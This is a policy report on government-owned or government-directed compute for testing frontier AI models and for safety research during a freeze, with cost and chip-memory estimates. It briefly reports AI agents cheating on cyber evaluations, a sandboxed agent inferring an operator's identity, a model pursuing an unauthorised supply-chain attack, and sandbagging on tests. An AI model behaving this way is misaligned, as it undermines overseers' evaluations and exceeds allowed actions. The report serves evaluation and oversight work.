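# Government-controlled compute for testing frontier AI and for safety research in an emergency

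## What government-controlled compute is and what it would be used for

Government-controlled compute is computing capacity that a state owns, or can direct by contract or by law, regardless of who operates it. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) defines compute as the services, hardware and infrastructure behind computation in general, and notes that in discussions of AI the word often means the specialised chips that train and run models in data centres. Much of the compute that governments have is used for scientific research. Researchers apply to the US Department of Energy for time on its supercomputers, and the European Union has budgeted about 7 billion euros for 2021 to 2027 for a shared network that researchers use free of charge.

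Two other uses concern the safety of AI itself. One is testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) independently of the companies that build them. The other is continuing safety research during a freeze, which is a halt, ordered by one government or agreed on by several, to private development of more capable AI. For either use, a government needs chips, a model to run on them, and the right to run that model.

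### Models and the units of computing

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the text or image it is given. A mid-sized model might have 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk. Anyone who has the file can copy the model, alter it and, with enough hardware, run it.

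Training is the process that sets the weights. A computer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this over trillions of words. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of extra material. A few thousand sample letters can teach a general model a law firm's house style, and a similarly small set of examples can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Inference is running the model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

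Most users have only API access to a model, meaning that they send a request over a network and receive the output while the weights stay on the machines of the developer or a cloud company. A shop's customer-service chatbot typically sends each question to a distant data centre in this way. Some developers instead publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run.

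Most of this work runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), which manufacturers first developed for video games. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point, costs about as much as a new car. Public research programmes usually allocate time in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, so eight GPUs running through a 48-hour weekend use 384 GPU-hours. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.7, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. The speed of a large machine is usually measured in AI exaFLOPS. One AI exaFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) low-precision operations per second. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum a second, they would need about four years to do as many operations as such a machine does in one second.

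Nagar and Eaves put the capacity of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing, at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or roughly 5,000 H100s. That is a peak rate of about 750 trillion operations a second per chip, and real training runs often reach less than half of it.

A rule of thumb connects these units. Training takes about six FLOP for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

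training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On 5,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak, that would take about 48 days, or 5.8 million GPU-hours. By the same formula, fine-tuning the model on ten million tokens, the length of about eighty novels, would take about four GPU-hours. Inference needs only about two FLOP per weight and token, so one chip at peak speed could produce a 500-token answer in roughly a tenth of a second. Frontier models are larger and tests can involve a great many answers, but training takes so much more compute than fine-tuning or inference that a government cluster far too small to train a frontier model might still be big enough to test one.

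### Three kinds of control

Ownership gives a government the firmest control over compute. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Isambard-AI in the UK are both state-owned. The owner decides who uses the computer and can, at least in principle, remove other users' work from it. But the state still depends on the companies that make the parts. Lockwood, in *the national security case for public ai*, a critique of the argument that the US needs public AI for its security, points out that chipmakers all rely on the factories of one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. A government that owns its data centre would still need TSMC to make replacement chips.

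Contracted capacity belongs to a company, which runs it and rents it out. The government controls it only as far as the contract allows. The contract's wording determines, for example, whether the company may read what passes through its servers or end the service at short notice. Many public programmes combine government-owned and company-owned capacity. NAIRR, for example, combines federal supercomputers with cloud credits donated by Microsoft, Nvidia and other firms. A donation gives a government less control over the capacity than a paid contract would. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025), a study of nine governments, sorts their approaches into outsourced provision (roughly, renting), networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options (roughly, owning).

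A state could also direct private computing capacity by law. For example, a government might order a cloud company to set aside 10,000 GPUs for public work for sixty days. Private capacity is far larger than what states own, but a government controls none of it until a statute covers the case, the government issues the order, and the company's engineers carry it out.

### The government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after their release. Its listed resources include £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. AISI's *How we're working with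 frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations".

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's press release that month, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, reports that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

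CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The center's remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). Five developers (Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) had joined by May 2026, but the center lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

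### The two jobs

In an independent test, someone other than the developer chooses the tasks, runs them and judges the results. The testers might ask the model to break into a simulated company network or give advice on making a pathogen, and they also try to bypass its safeguards through prompting. The findings matter most before release, while the developer can still fix or withhold the model.

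The second job, safety research in an emergency, is hypothetical. In a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited to a parliamentary committee in November 2026, AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If governments stopped private development for that reason, researchers could make the most of the pause by improving these techniques. To do that, they would need to run existing models, fine-tune them and study their internals.

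Companies have so far chosen for themselves when and how to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). During such a delay, the developer keeps its staff, machines and model. A mandatory freeze could be much harsher. A mild version would forbid new training runs but let companies keep serving their existing models, so outside researchers would keep their API access. A strict version would also shut those models down, and researchers would then need a copy of the weights and somewhere permitted to run it.

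### Whether the machines need to be separate

Harvard's Ash Center makes the general case for public AI infrastructure, arguing that it would free governments from reliance on "market actors with potentially conflicting interests". For testing and for a freeze, the main arguments are secrecy, freedom to alter the model, and continuity.

Test questions should stay secret because a developer that knows them can train its model to answer them well. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST had announced a platform in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data. When a tester uses an API, every question goes to a computer run by the developer or its cloud supplier. The developer can promise not to store or read the questions, and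 may well keep that promise, but an outside tester has difficulty checking. If the government runs the model on its own machine, the questions stay on its premises.

A tester who holds the weights can also do things that an API rarely allows, such as fine-tuning away the model's refusals to find out what it can do, or recording its internal calculations as it runs. Developers can supply some of this themselves, and they frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's press release. But the tester can then study only the changes the developer has agreed to make, and has to ask before trying a new one.

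Government-controlled compute protects against a loss of developer cooperation only if the model weights are already on it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, citing press reports, that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The episode is weaker evidence for public machines than it may seem, because AISI already had priority on public supercomputers and more GPUs would not have given it the missing models.

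The opposing view is that rented cloud capacity, or government testers working inside the developers, would serve as well and cost less. Chips age quickly, and a government that rents can move to newer ones. If testers work at the developer, it doesn't have to send the model's weights to a second site, where they could also be stolen. The testers may also learn more from training records and engineers than they could from the weights alone. AISI already reports "privileged access" to companies' development approaches.

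On this view, testers' independence depends on who employs and pays them. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, with government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres work under government contract, have secure facilities, and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess.

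The case against government-controlled compute is strong for testing in ordinary times, since CAISI's 40 evaluations rested on agreements with the companies, but it is weaker for a freeze. Testers working inside a developer can't continue if the developer shuts its machines down, and several cloud companies are developers themselves. Microsoft donates computing to NAIRR and also submits its own models to CAISI, so a government that relied on Microsoft's cloud during a freeze would be renting from a company that the freeze restrained. The same GPUs can also do safety research one day and train a more capable model the next, so whoever enforces a freeze has a reason to want the permitted work done on machines that the state can inspect.

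### What a usable machine requires

A computing resource can support frontier AI testing or emergency safety research only if it has enough suitable chips that are free when the government needs them. A supercomputer whose time is already promised to climate scientists has less capacity available than its peak performance suggests. Critics cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute question the scale of public investment in such a concentrated industry.

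A government needs a model's weights to run it on government-controlled compute. The weights of an open-weight model are publicly available, so CAISI didn't have to ask the Chinese company Z.ai for them when it assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The developer of a closed model must hand over the weights, either voluntarily or under legal compulsion.

The site must be secure against people who might try to steal the model's weights and against the model itself, which may attack other systems during a test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has had trouble with the second threat, and has published a report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation. In October 2026, AISI described changes to the security of its evaluations and "the work that remains".

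Finally, someone must have the authority to use the computer for testing and safety research. That requires rules on who may apply for time and for what work, the power to displace other users in an emergency, and a legal basis for obtaining a model if its developer refuses to provide it.

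## What it takes to test a model that runs on its developer's machines

When a government tests a closed model through an API, it supplies the tasks, the computers on which the model acts, and the grading. This requires little hardware, but it does require money for tokens and the developer's permission to use large numbers of them in a short time.

### One evaluation, step by step

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack in which a model tries to take over a fictional company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates it would take a human about 20 hours.

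The testers first build the network, usually out of virtual machines (simulated computers that run as software on a server). An evaluation program, such as AISI's open-source Inspect, then uses the API to send the model a description of the goal and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with text that includes a command, for example to scan the network for other machines. The program runs the command on the simulated network, adds the output to the transcript, and sends the transcript back to the model, which replies with its next command. This continues until the model reaches the goal or uses up its token allowance, and the score is the number of steps it completed.

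Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses Inspect for a very different test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, sets models 68 mathematical conjectures that were all unsolved in August 2026. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Every attempt uses two containers (sealed-off software environments) without network access. In one, the model writes its proof and can run any command. The other holds a clean copy of Lean and the checking program. Only the finished proof passes from the first to the second, so a model that tampers with its workspace can't change the verdict. Testers have good reason for this precaution, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

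A second model often grades answers that can't be checked mechanically. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to mark answers to medical and academic questions. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says that AISI staff calibrate such graders against human experts' scores.

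Almost everything on the tester's side runs on ordinary servers. Conventional processors can host a simulated network or check a proof, and the program that calls the API spends much of its time waiting for replies. A supercomputer would hardly shorten the wait, because reply speed depends on the developer's chips. In Epoch's test, the two successful attempts in the official run took 15 and 16 hours of working time.

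A tester can save time by running many attempts at once, but only up to its quota, the number of tokens per minute that the developer will process for it. AISI has a suite of 71 narrow cyber tasks. Five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 17.75 billion tokens. Finishing them in five days would take a quota of about 2.5 million tokens per minute. Five days is a realistic deadline, since in 2024 AISI wanted its lightest, automated tests to take a few days, its standard tests one to two weeks, and its deepest assessments several weeks.

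The servers also need strong security, because the model's commands run on them even though its weights are elsewhere. In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. In AISI's later incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which is an attack through software or services that the target relies on.

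### What the tokens cost

AISI gave Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, ten attempts at The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens each. The model completed the attack three times and averaged 22 of the 32 steps.

Most of those tokens are repeated, because the program resends the whole transcript to the model at every turn and all of it counts as input. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript is 120,000 tokens long after 60 turns, but the model has processed about 3.7 million. McFadyen and colleagues replaced the older turns with a summary whenever the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, so that the model could work for longer than its memory would otherwise allow.

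Ten attempts at 100 million tokens each would use one billion tokens. If a developer charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the bill would range from $4,000 for all input to $20,000 for all output, and would be near the lower figure if most tokens were input. Even that is probably too high, since developers charge less for text that their servers have recently processed and stored. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that these cached tokens are around ten times cheaper.

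Actual spending supports this. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and that none reached $60. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $1,200. The models in that study came out by November 2025, but newer ones may cost more per token.

Testing is expensive because it takes many attempts. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on 398 tasks from five benchmarks, with each model making five attempts at each task under each of two sets of conditions. Those nearly 24,000 attempts had a combined allowance of about 330 billion tokens. At $4 per million tokens, the full allowance would cost $1.3 million, about an eighth of what CAISI reportedly receives in a year. The real cost would have been lower because successful attempts often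 ended early.

According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt at each of the benchmark's 68 problems, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt, so a full run costs at most $20,400. Epoch calculates spending at each model's standard API prices, according to the benchmark's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more. All the attempts together used over $220,000 of compute.

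Each solution to those three extra problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so all of them would have counted as failures under the $300 cap.

### How the budget changes the score

Test-time compute is the amount of computing a model uses while working on a task, which testers usually measure in tokens. In a March study, AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluations typically allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

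In these tests, success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5 points would take nearly 50 million more tokens per attempt, and the 5 after that nearly 100 million more.

More tokens don't help equally everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones:

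| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
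| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. When AISI started from a lower budget, an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores, however, levelled off within a budget of only 16,000 tokens. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit.

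These gains may overstate what a model would achieve in ordinary use. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or the last answer counted. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. But the generous scoring seems fair for hacking, because an attacker can try again and can usually see whether a break-in worked.

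AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, explains why a fixed token limit matters more as models improve. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the number of tokens a model needed rose nearly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task would take billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

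The number of tokens a model can use in a test has a large effect on headline results. The AI Security Institute had used a limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep its results comparable over the years, while acknowledging that this understated what models could do. With that limit, the best current models succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours, but with 50 million tokens they reach the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. A government with only enough compute to test at the lower limit would seriously underestimate the risk.

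AISI's figures also suggest that the token budget for each attempt at the hardest feasible task must grow by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 6 every year. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the best models can handle has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. The estimate assumes that the tokens required grow in proportion to task length or, as AISI's data allow, a little more slowly. AISI has tested this relationship only on cyber and software tasks, and more efficient models could weaken it.

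### The yearly rise in benchmark costs

Gundlach and colleagues measured the trend in dollars. For models available between April 2024 and November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token at the time. The benchmarks covered graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. The cost of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark, while the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

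The price of inference can fall while the cost of getting the best score rises, because better scores take so much more computing. If the price falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much as before. A government tester mostly faces the rising cost, since its job is to examine the newest models. It benefits from the falling price when it checks whether a cheaper or open-weight model has caught up with an older frontier model.

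The range is too wide to plan a budget on. A testing programme that costs $100,000 today would cost $900,000 in two years if costs tripled annually, and over $32 million at the highest rate. The evidence on software consists of only 21 price points, and the average cost of running that benchmark stayed roughly flat even though some models cost thousands of dollars to run. The study also leaves out the newer, longer agent benchmarks, which it describes as becoming prohibitively expensive. Those benchmarks most resemble AISI's cyber tests.

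### Stopping early

AISI has tried to limit the cost of testing by cutting unnecessary repetition. A model's results vary between attempts, so evaluators repeat each task, usually a number of times fixed in advance. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that instead determines during the evaluation when to stop.

As results come in, optstop estimates the model's success rate and a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true rate. It ends the evaluation when the interval becomes narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen, or when the interval stops shrinking, since more attempts would then add little. It applies these rules both to repeated attempts at one task and to groups of tasks. A model that produces a working weapon design once in 200 attempts is still dangerous, so optstop keeps testing for longer when successes are rare. If the estimated success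 rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the chosen width.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested the tool, optstop, in nine settings that combined three types of scoring with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions repeated ten times, or roughly 2,000 trials. Pilditch ran all the trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have cut between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

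The savings would be smaller for the most expensive tests. Pilditch used question-and-answer and writing benchmarks but no long agent tasks, and notes that evaluations with fewer questions or repetitions leave less to cut. The Last Ones is a single task with ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Narrowing that range to the five-point interval Pilditch used would take about 1,600 attempts, or up to 160 billion tokens, so an evaluator has no surplus attempts to drop. AISI responds that when each trial is long and expensive, avoiding even a few saves a lot. That would apply to a large suite of cyber tasks, where optstop could end the easy ones early and leave more money for the hard ones.

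### What an API can't provide

Without the weights, a tester can do little fine-tuning. Some developers offer it through an API, but they choose which models it covers and what training data they accept. AISI's *Early lessons* lists fine-tuning among the ways to bring out abilities that a model doesn't show when simply asked. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them freely, so a test without fine-tuning may underestimate what the thief could do.

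The tester also cannot normally see the model's internal activity. Researchers would like to use this activity to detect sandbagging, which is deliberately poor performance on a test, because a sandbagging model's written answers might look just like those of a weak model.

A tester also can't easily confirm which model is answering. The tester's request names a model, but the developer's servers determine which weights respond. Even small differences between versions can matter a great deal. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier version failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. The later one was the first model to solve both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to McFadyen and colleagues. AISI knew that it had two versions. A tester who didn't know might notice that the answers had changed,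 but couldn't prove that customers later received the same model they had tested.

Testers also lose access when the developer withdraws it, as reportedly happened to AISI for 17 days in September 2026. Even without a dispute, developers retire old models. If testers later learn that their budget for a test was too small, they can't repeat it on a retired model with a larger budget.

Developers can remove some of these limits without handing over the weights. They already give CAISI model versions with fewer safeguards, and AISI has tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and tried to defeat the internal monitoring systems of frontier companies. A developer could also use its own machines to fine-tune a model on material the tester supplies, or to record the model's internal activity during a test.

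This addresses the first two limits well, provided the developer agrees to each experiment. Identity is harder to confirm, but an inspector at the data centre could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the released model's weights. Ensuring continuity would require giving the government its own copy of the weights.

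## What it takes to run and alter a frontier model on government machines

A government with its own copy of a model's weights has to supply the chips to run the model, whereas the developer supplies them for testing through an API. About 16 chips can run a model with a trillion weights, and a few hundred can retrain one, which is few compared with the number in a large AI data centre. Protecting the weights from theft is likely to be harder than getting the chips.

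### What a copy of the weights allows

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends questions and sees only the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal numbers. White-box access covers the weights, the model's architecture, the training data and the developer's documentation. A government that received only the weights would have less than full white-box access and couldn't check, for example, whether the training data included the test questions.

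With access to the weights, testers can fine-tune the model, which can expose sandbagging as well as remove refusals. If a model has been hiding a skill, a few correct solutions may bring it out, whereas a model without the skill would need far more examples to learn it. The two cases can be hard to tell apart because fine-tuning can also teach the skill, so testers need to keep the training set small and the test tasks separate from it.

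Researchers can also study the model's internal activity. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations while the model answers honestly and while it follows an instruction to lie, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. A good probe might flag a lie that isn't apparent from the text. But a probe trained on lies the model was instructed to tell may miss other kinds of deception.

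Recordings of a model's activations take up a lot of space. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights, has 126 layers that each produce 16,384 activations per token. Storing all of them at two bytes each takes about 4 megabytes per token, or more than 500 gigabytes for a transcript of 130,000 tokens. Recording a single layer would take about 4 gigabytes.

Some test data must never reach a developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo proposing a larger version of CAISI called CAISI+, gives the example of tests on nuclear weapons design. A tester can't send classified questions to a company's servers, but might be able to use a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner can't read. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot of one on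 cloud machines, with staff from AISI and Anthropic. The enclave was meant to hide the tester's questions from the developer and the developer's model from the tester.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. They note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related security technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once they have made the chip. A government would probably still want its own machine for nuclear questions.

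### Fitting the model into memory

A GPU works quickly only on data in its own memory, so a large model has to be split across several chips. The minimum number is:

chips needed ≥ (parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory) / memory per chip

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters (individual weights), which take up 1,050 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's GH200, the chip in Isambard-AI, has 96 gigabytes of fast memory. Eleven of these chips hold 1,056 gigabytes, so the weights would fit with only 6 gigabytes to spare. Sixteen chips hold 1,536 gigabytes, which leaves 486 gigabytes for working memory.

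Whoever runs a model has some choice over how many bytes each parameter takes up. At two bytes, the weights of Mistral Large 4 would fill 22 chips, and at half a byte they would fit on six. But half a byte can represent only 16 values, so rounding to them may make the model slightly worse. A tester who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous should run it at the precision its developer uses.

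Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the arithmetic required but not the memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

Developers do not publish the sizes of closed frontier models, so a government planning a cluster would have to guess or ask the developers in confidence. A model three times as large would need about three times as many chips.

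Working memory consists mostly of the key-value cache. For every token in a transcript, the model stores numbers that it uses to produce later tokens. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the whole transcript for each new token. Llama 3.1 405B stores about 258,000 numbers per token, so at one byte each, a transcript of 130,000 tokens takes up 34 gigabytes. Some designs need much less memory. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, uses about 70 kilobytes per token, or 9 gigabytes for the same transcript.

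### Running many tests at once

Several test attempts can share one copy of the weights, since each attempt adds only its own cache. If Mistral Large 4 used as much cache per token as Llama, the 486 spare gigabytes would hold 14 transcripts of 130,000 tokens. If its cache were as small as DeepSeek's, they would hold 53. Both figures are upper limits, because each chip also needs a few gigabytes for intermediate results.

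AISI's suite of 71 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, comes to 355 attempts. To run them all at once with 14 per copy of the model, a government would need 26 copies on 416 chips. It could use fewer chips in total by running each copy on more chips. A copy on 32 chips has over 2,000 gigabytes of memory to spare, enough for 60 transcripts, so six copies on 192 chips would do. But the chips would spend more of their time passing data to each other. With the smaller cache, seven 16-chip copies would be enough, or 112 chips in all.

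A tester who can wait needs far fewer chips. The chips have to read the weights and all the caches from memory to produce one more token for each of 14 attempts. A GH200 reads about 4 terabytes per second, so 16 of them could do this about 42 times a second. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens, half of them written by the model, and the testing program summarises the transcript whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens. In an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, the model would then write about 750,000, since nearly all the rest is the same transcript counted again at every turn. The writing would take about five hours, and 26 batches of 14 attempts would take five and a half days.

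Real machines run well below this speed, and the model often has to wait for its tools, so 16 chips would more realistically take two weeks. A cluster of 128 chips could do the same work in about two days.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every weight takes around eleven times as much memory as running the model. For each weight, the chips must store the weight itself (two bytes) and a gradient (two bytes), which records how the model's error would change if that weight changed. They must also store data for the optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients, at four bytes each. This brings the total to 16 bytes per weight.

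For Mistral Large 4 that comes to 16.8 terabytes, which would fill 175 chips and leave no room for activations, so a government might use 256. Fine-tuning on ten million tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 58 GPU-hours at the speeds assumed earlier, and 256 chips could finish it in a quarter of an hour. Because the computation is so short, a tester willing to accept a slower run could keep the optimiser's data in the servers' ordinary memory and use fewer chips.

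Low-rank adaptation uses less memory than full training because it leaves the original weights as they are and trains only a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. An adapter 1% of the size of Mistral Large 4 would need 168 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. The frozen weights would take up 2,100 gigabytes at two bytes each, so everything would fit on 24 chips. Adapters are often enough to remove a model's refusals, but a tester looking for the upper limit of what a model can do may still want to train all of it.

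The table applies the same arithmetic to models of other sizes. It assumes chips with 96 gigabytes of memory and, for running the model, one byte per parameter. The figures for running the model are rounded up to whole servers of eight chips, and those for fine-tuning leave out activations.

| Parameters | Chips for weights alone | Chips for one running copy | Chips to train an adapter | Chips to fine-tune every weight |
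|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1 405B) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 68 |
| 1.05 trillion (Mistral Large 4) | 11 | 16 | 24 | 175 |
| 3 trillion (hypothetical) | 32 | 48 | 68 | 500 |
| 10 trillion (hypothetical) | 105 | 160 | 225 | 1,667 |

### Would 128 to 512 GPUs be enough?

The CAISI+ memo cites an estimate that a "Trusted AI Verification and Evaluation Cluster" would need only 128 to 512 state-of-the-art GPUs. The memo compares this with the 16,000 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's Colossus cluster.

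The memo credits the estimate to "other researchers". It probably comes from *A Trusted AI Compute Cluster for AI Verification and Evaluation*, a March 2024 post by Lennart Heim, who researches AI and computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Heim co-wrote, cites the post as an earlier use of the term "trusted clusters". The memo repeats the range without stating the model size, chip or number of simultaneous tests it assumes. The memory calculation gives some idea of what those assumptions would have to be.

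If each chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, a cluster of 128, the low end of the range, is enough to test a model the size of Mistral Large 4. It could run eight copies of the model or train five adapters at a time, but it couldn't fine-tune every weight. With 512 chips, a government could set aside 256 for full fine-tuning and still run 16 copies. For a model of 3 trillion parameters, 512 chips could run ten copies, but full fine-tuning would leave almost no memory for activations. A 10-trillion-parameter model wouldn't run properly on 128 chips, and 512 would hold three copies.

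The size of the model a cluster can hold depends on the type of chip as well as the number. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when Heim wrote, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and its later Blackwell Ultra has 288. So 512 of the newer chips can hold a model more than three times as large as 512 of the older ones can.

Verification, unlike testing, checks whether a developer trained its model in the way it declared. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector re-runs random segments of the training on trusted chips and sees whether the results roughly match. If a developer used 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, re-running a ten-thousandth of the training would take 900 chip-days, or under two days on 512 similar chips. Re-running a thousandth would take two and a half weeks. The cluster would also need enough memory for full training. The inspector would have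 to run further tests as well, because a developer might be able to fake the records of a training run that never took place.

The range therefore looks reasonable for testing one or two models of up to a few trillion parameters at a time. It looks too low for fully fine-tuning much larger models or for several teams working on different models at once.

### The CAISI+ proposal

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes two sets of machines. The core would be a small, highly secure facility for analysing sensitive models, air-gapped so that no network connects it to the outside world. For less sensitive tests, CAISI+ would use a larger pool of computing at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, under a formal partnership.

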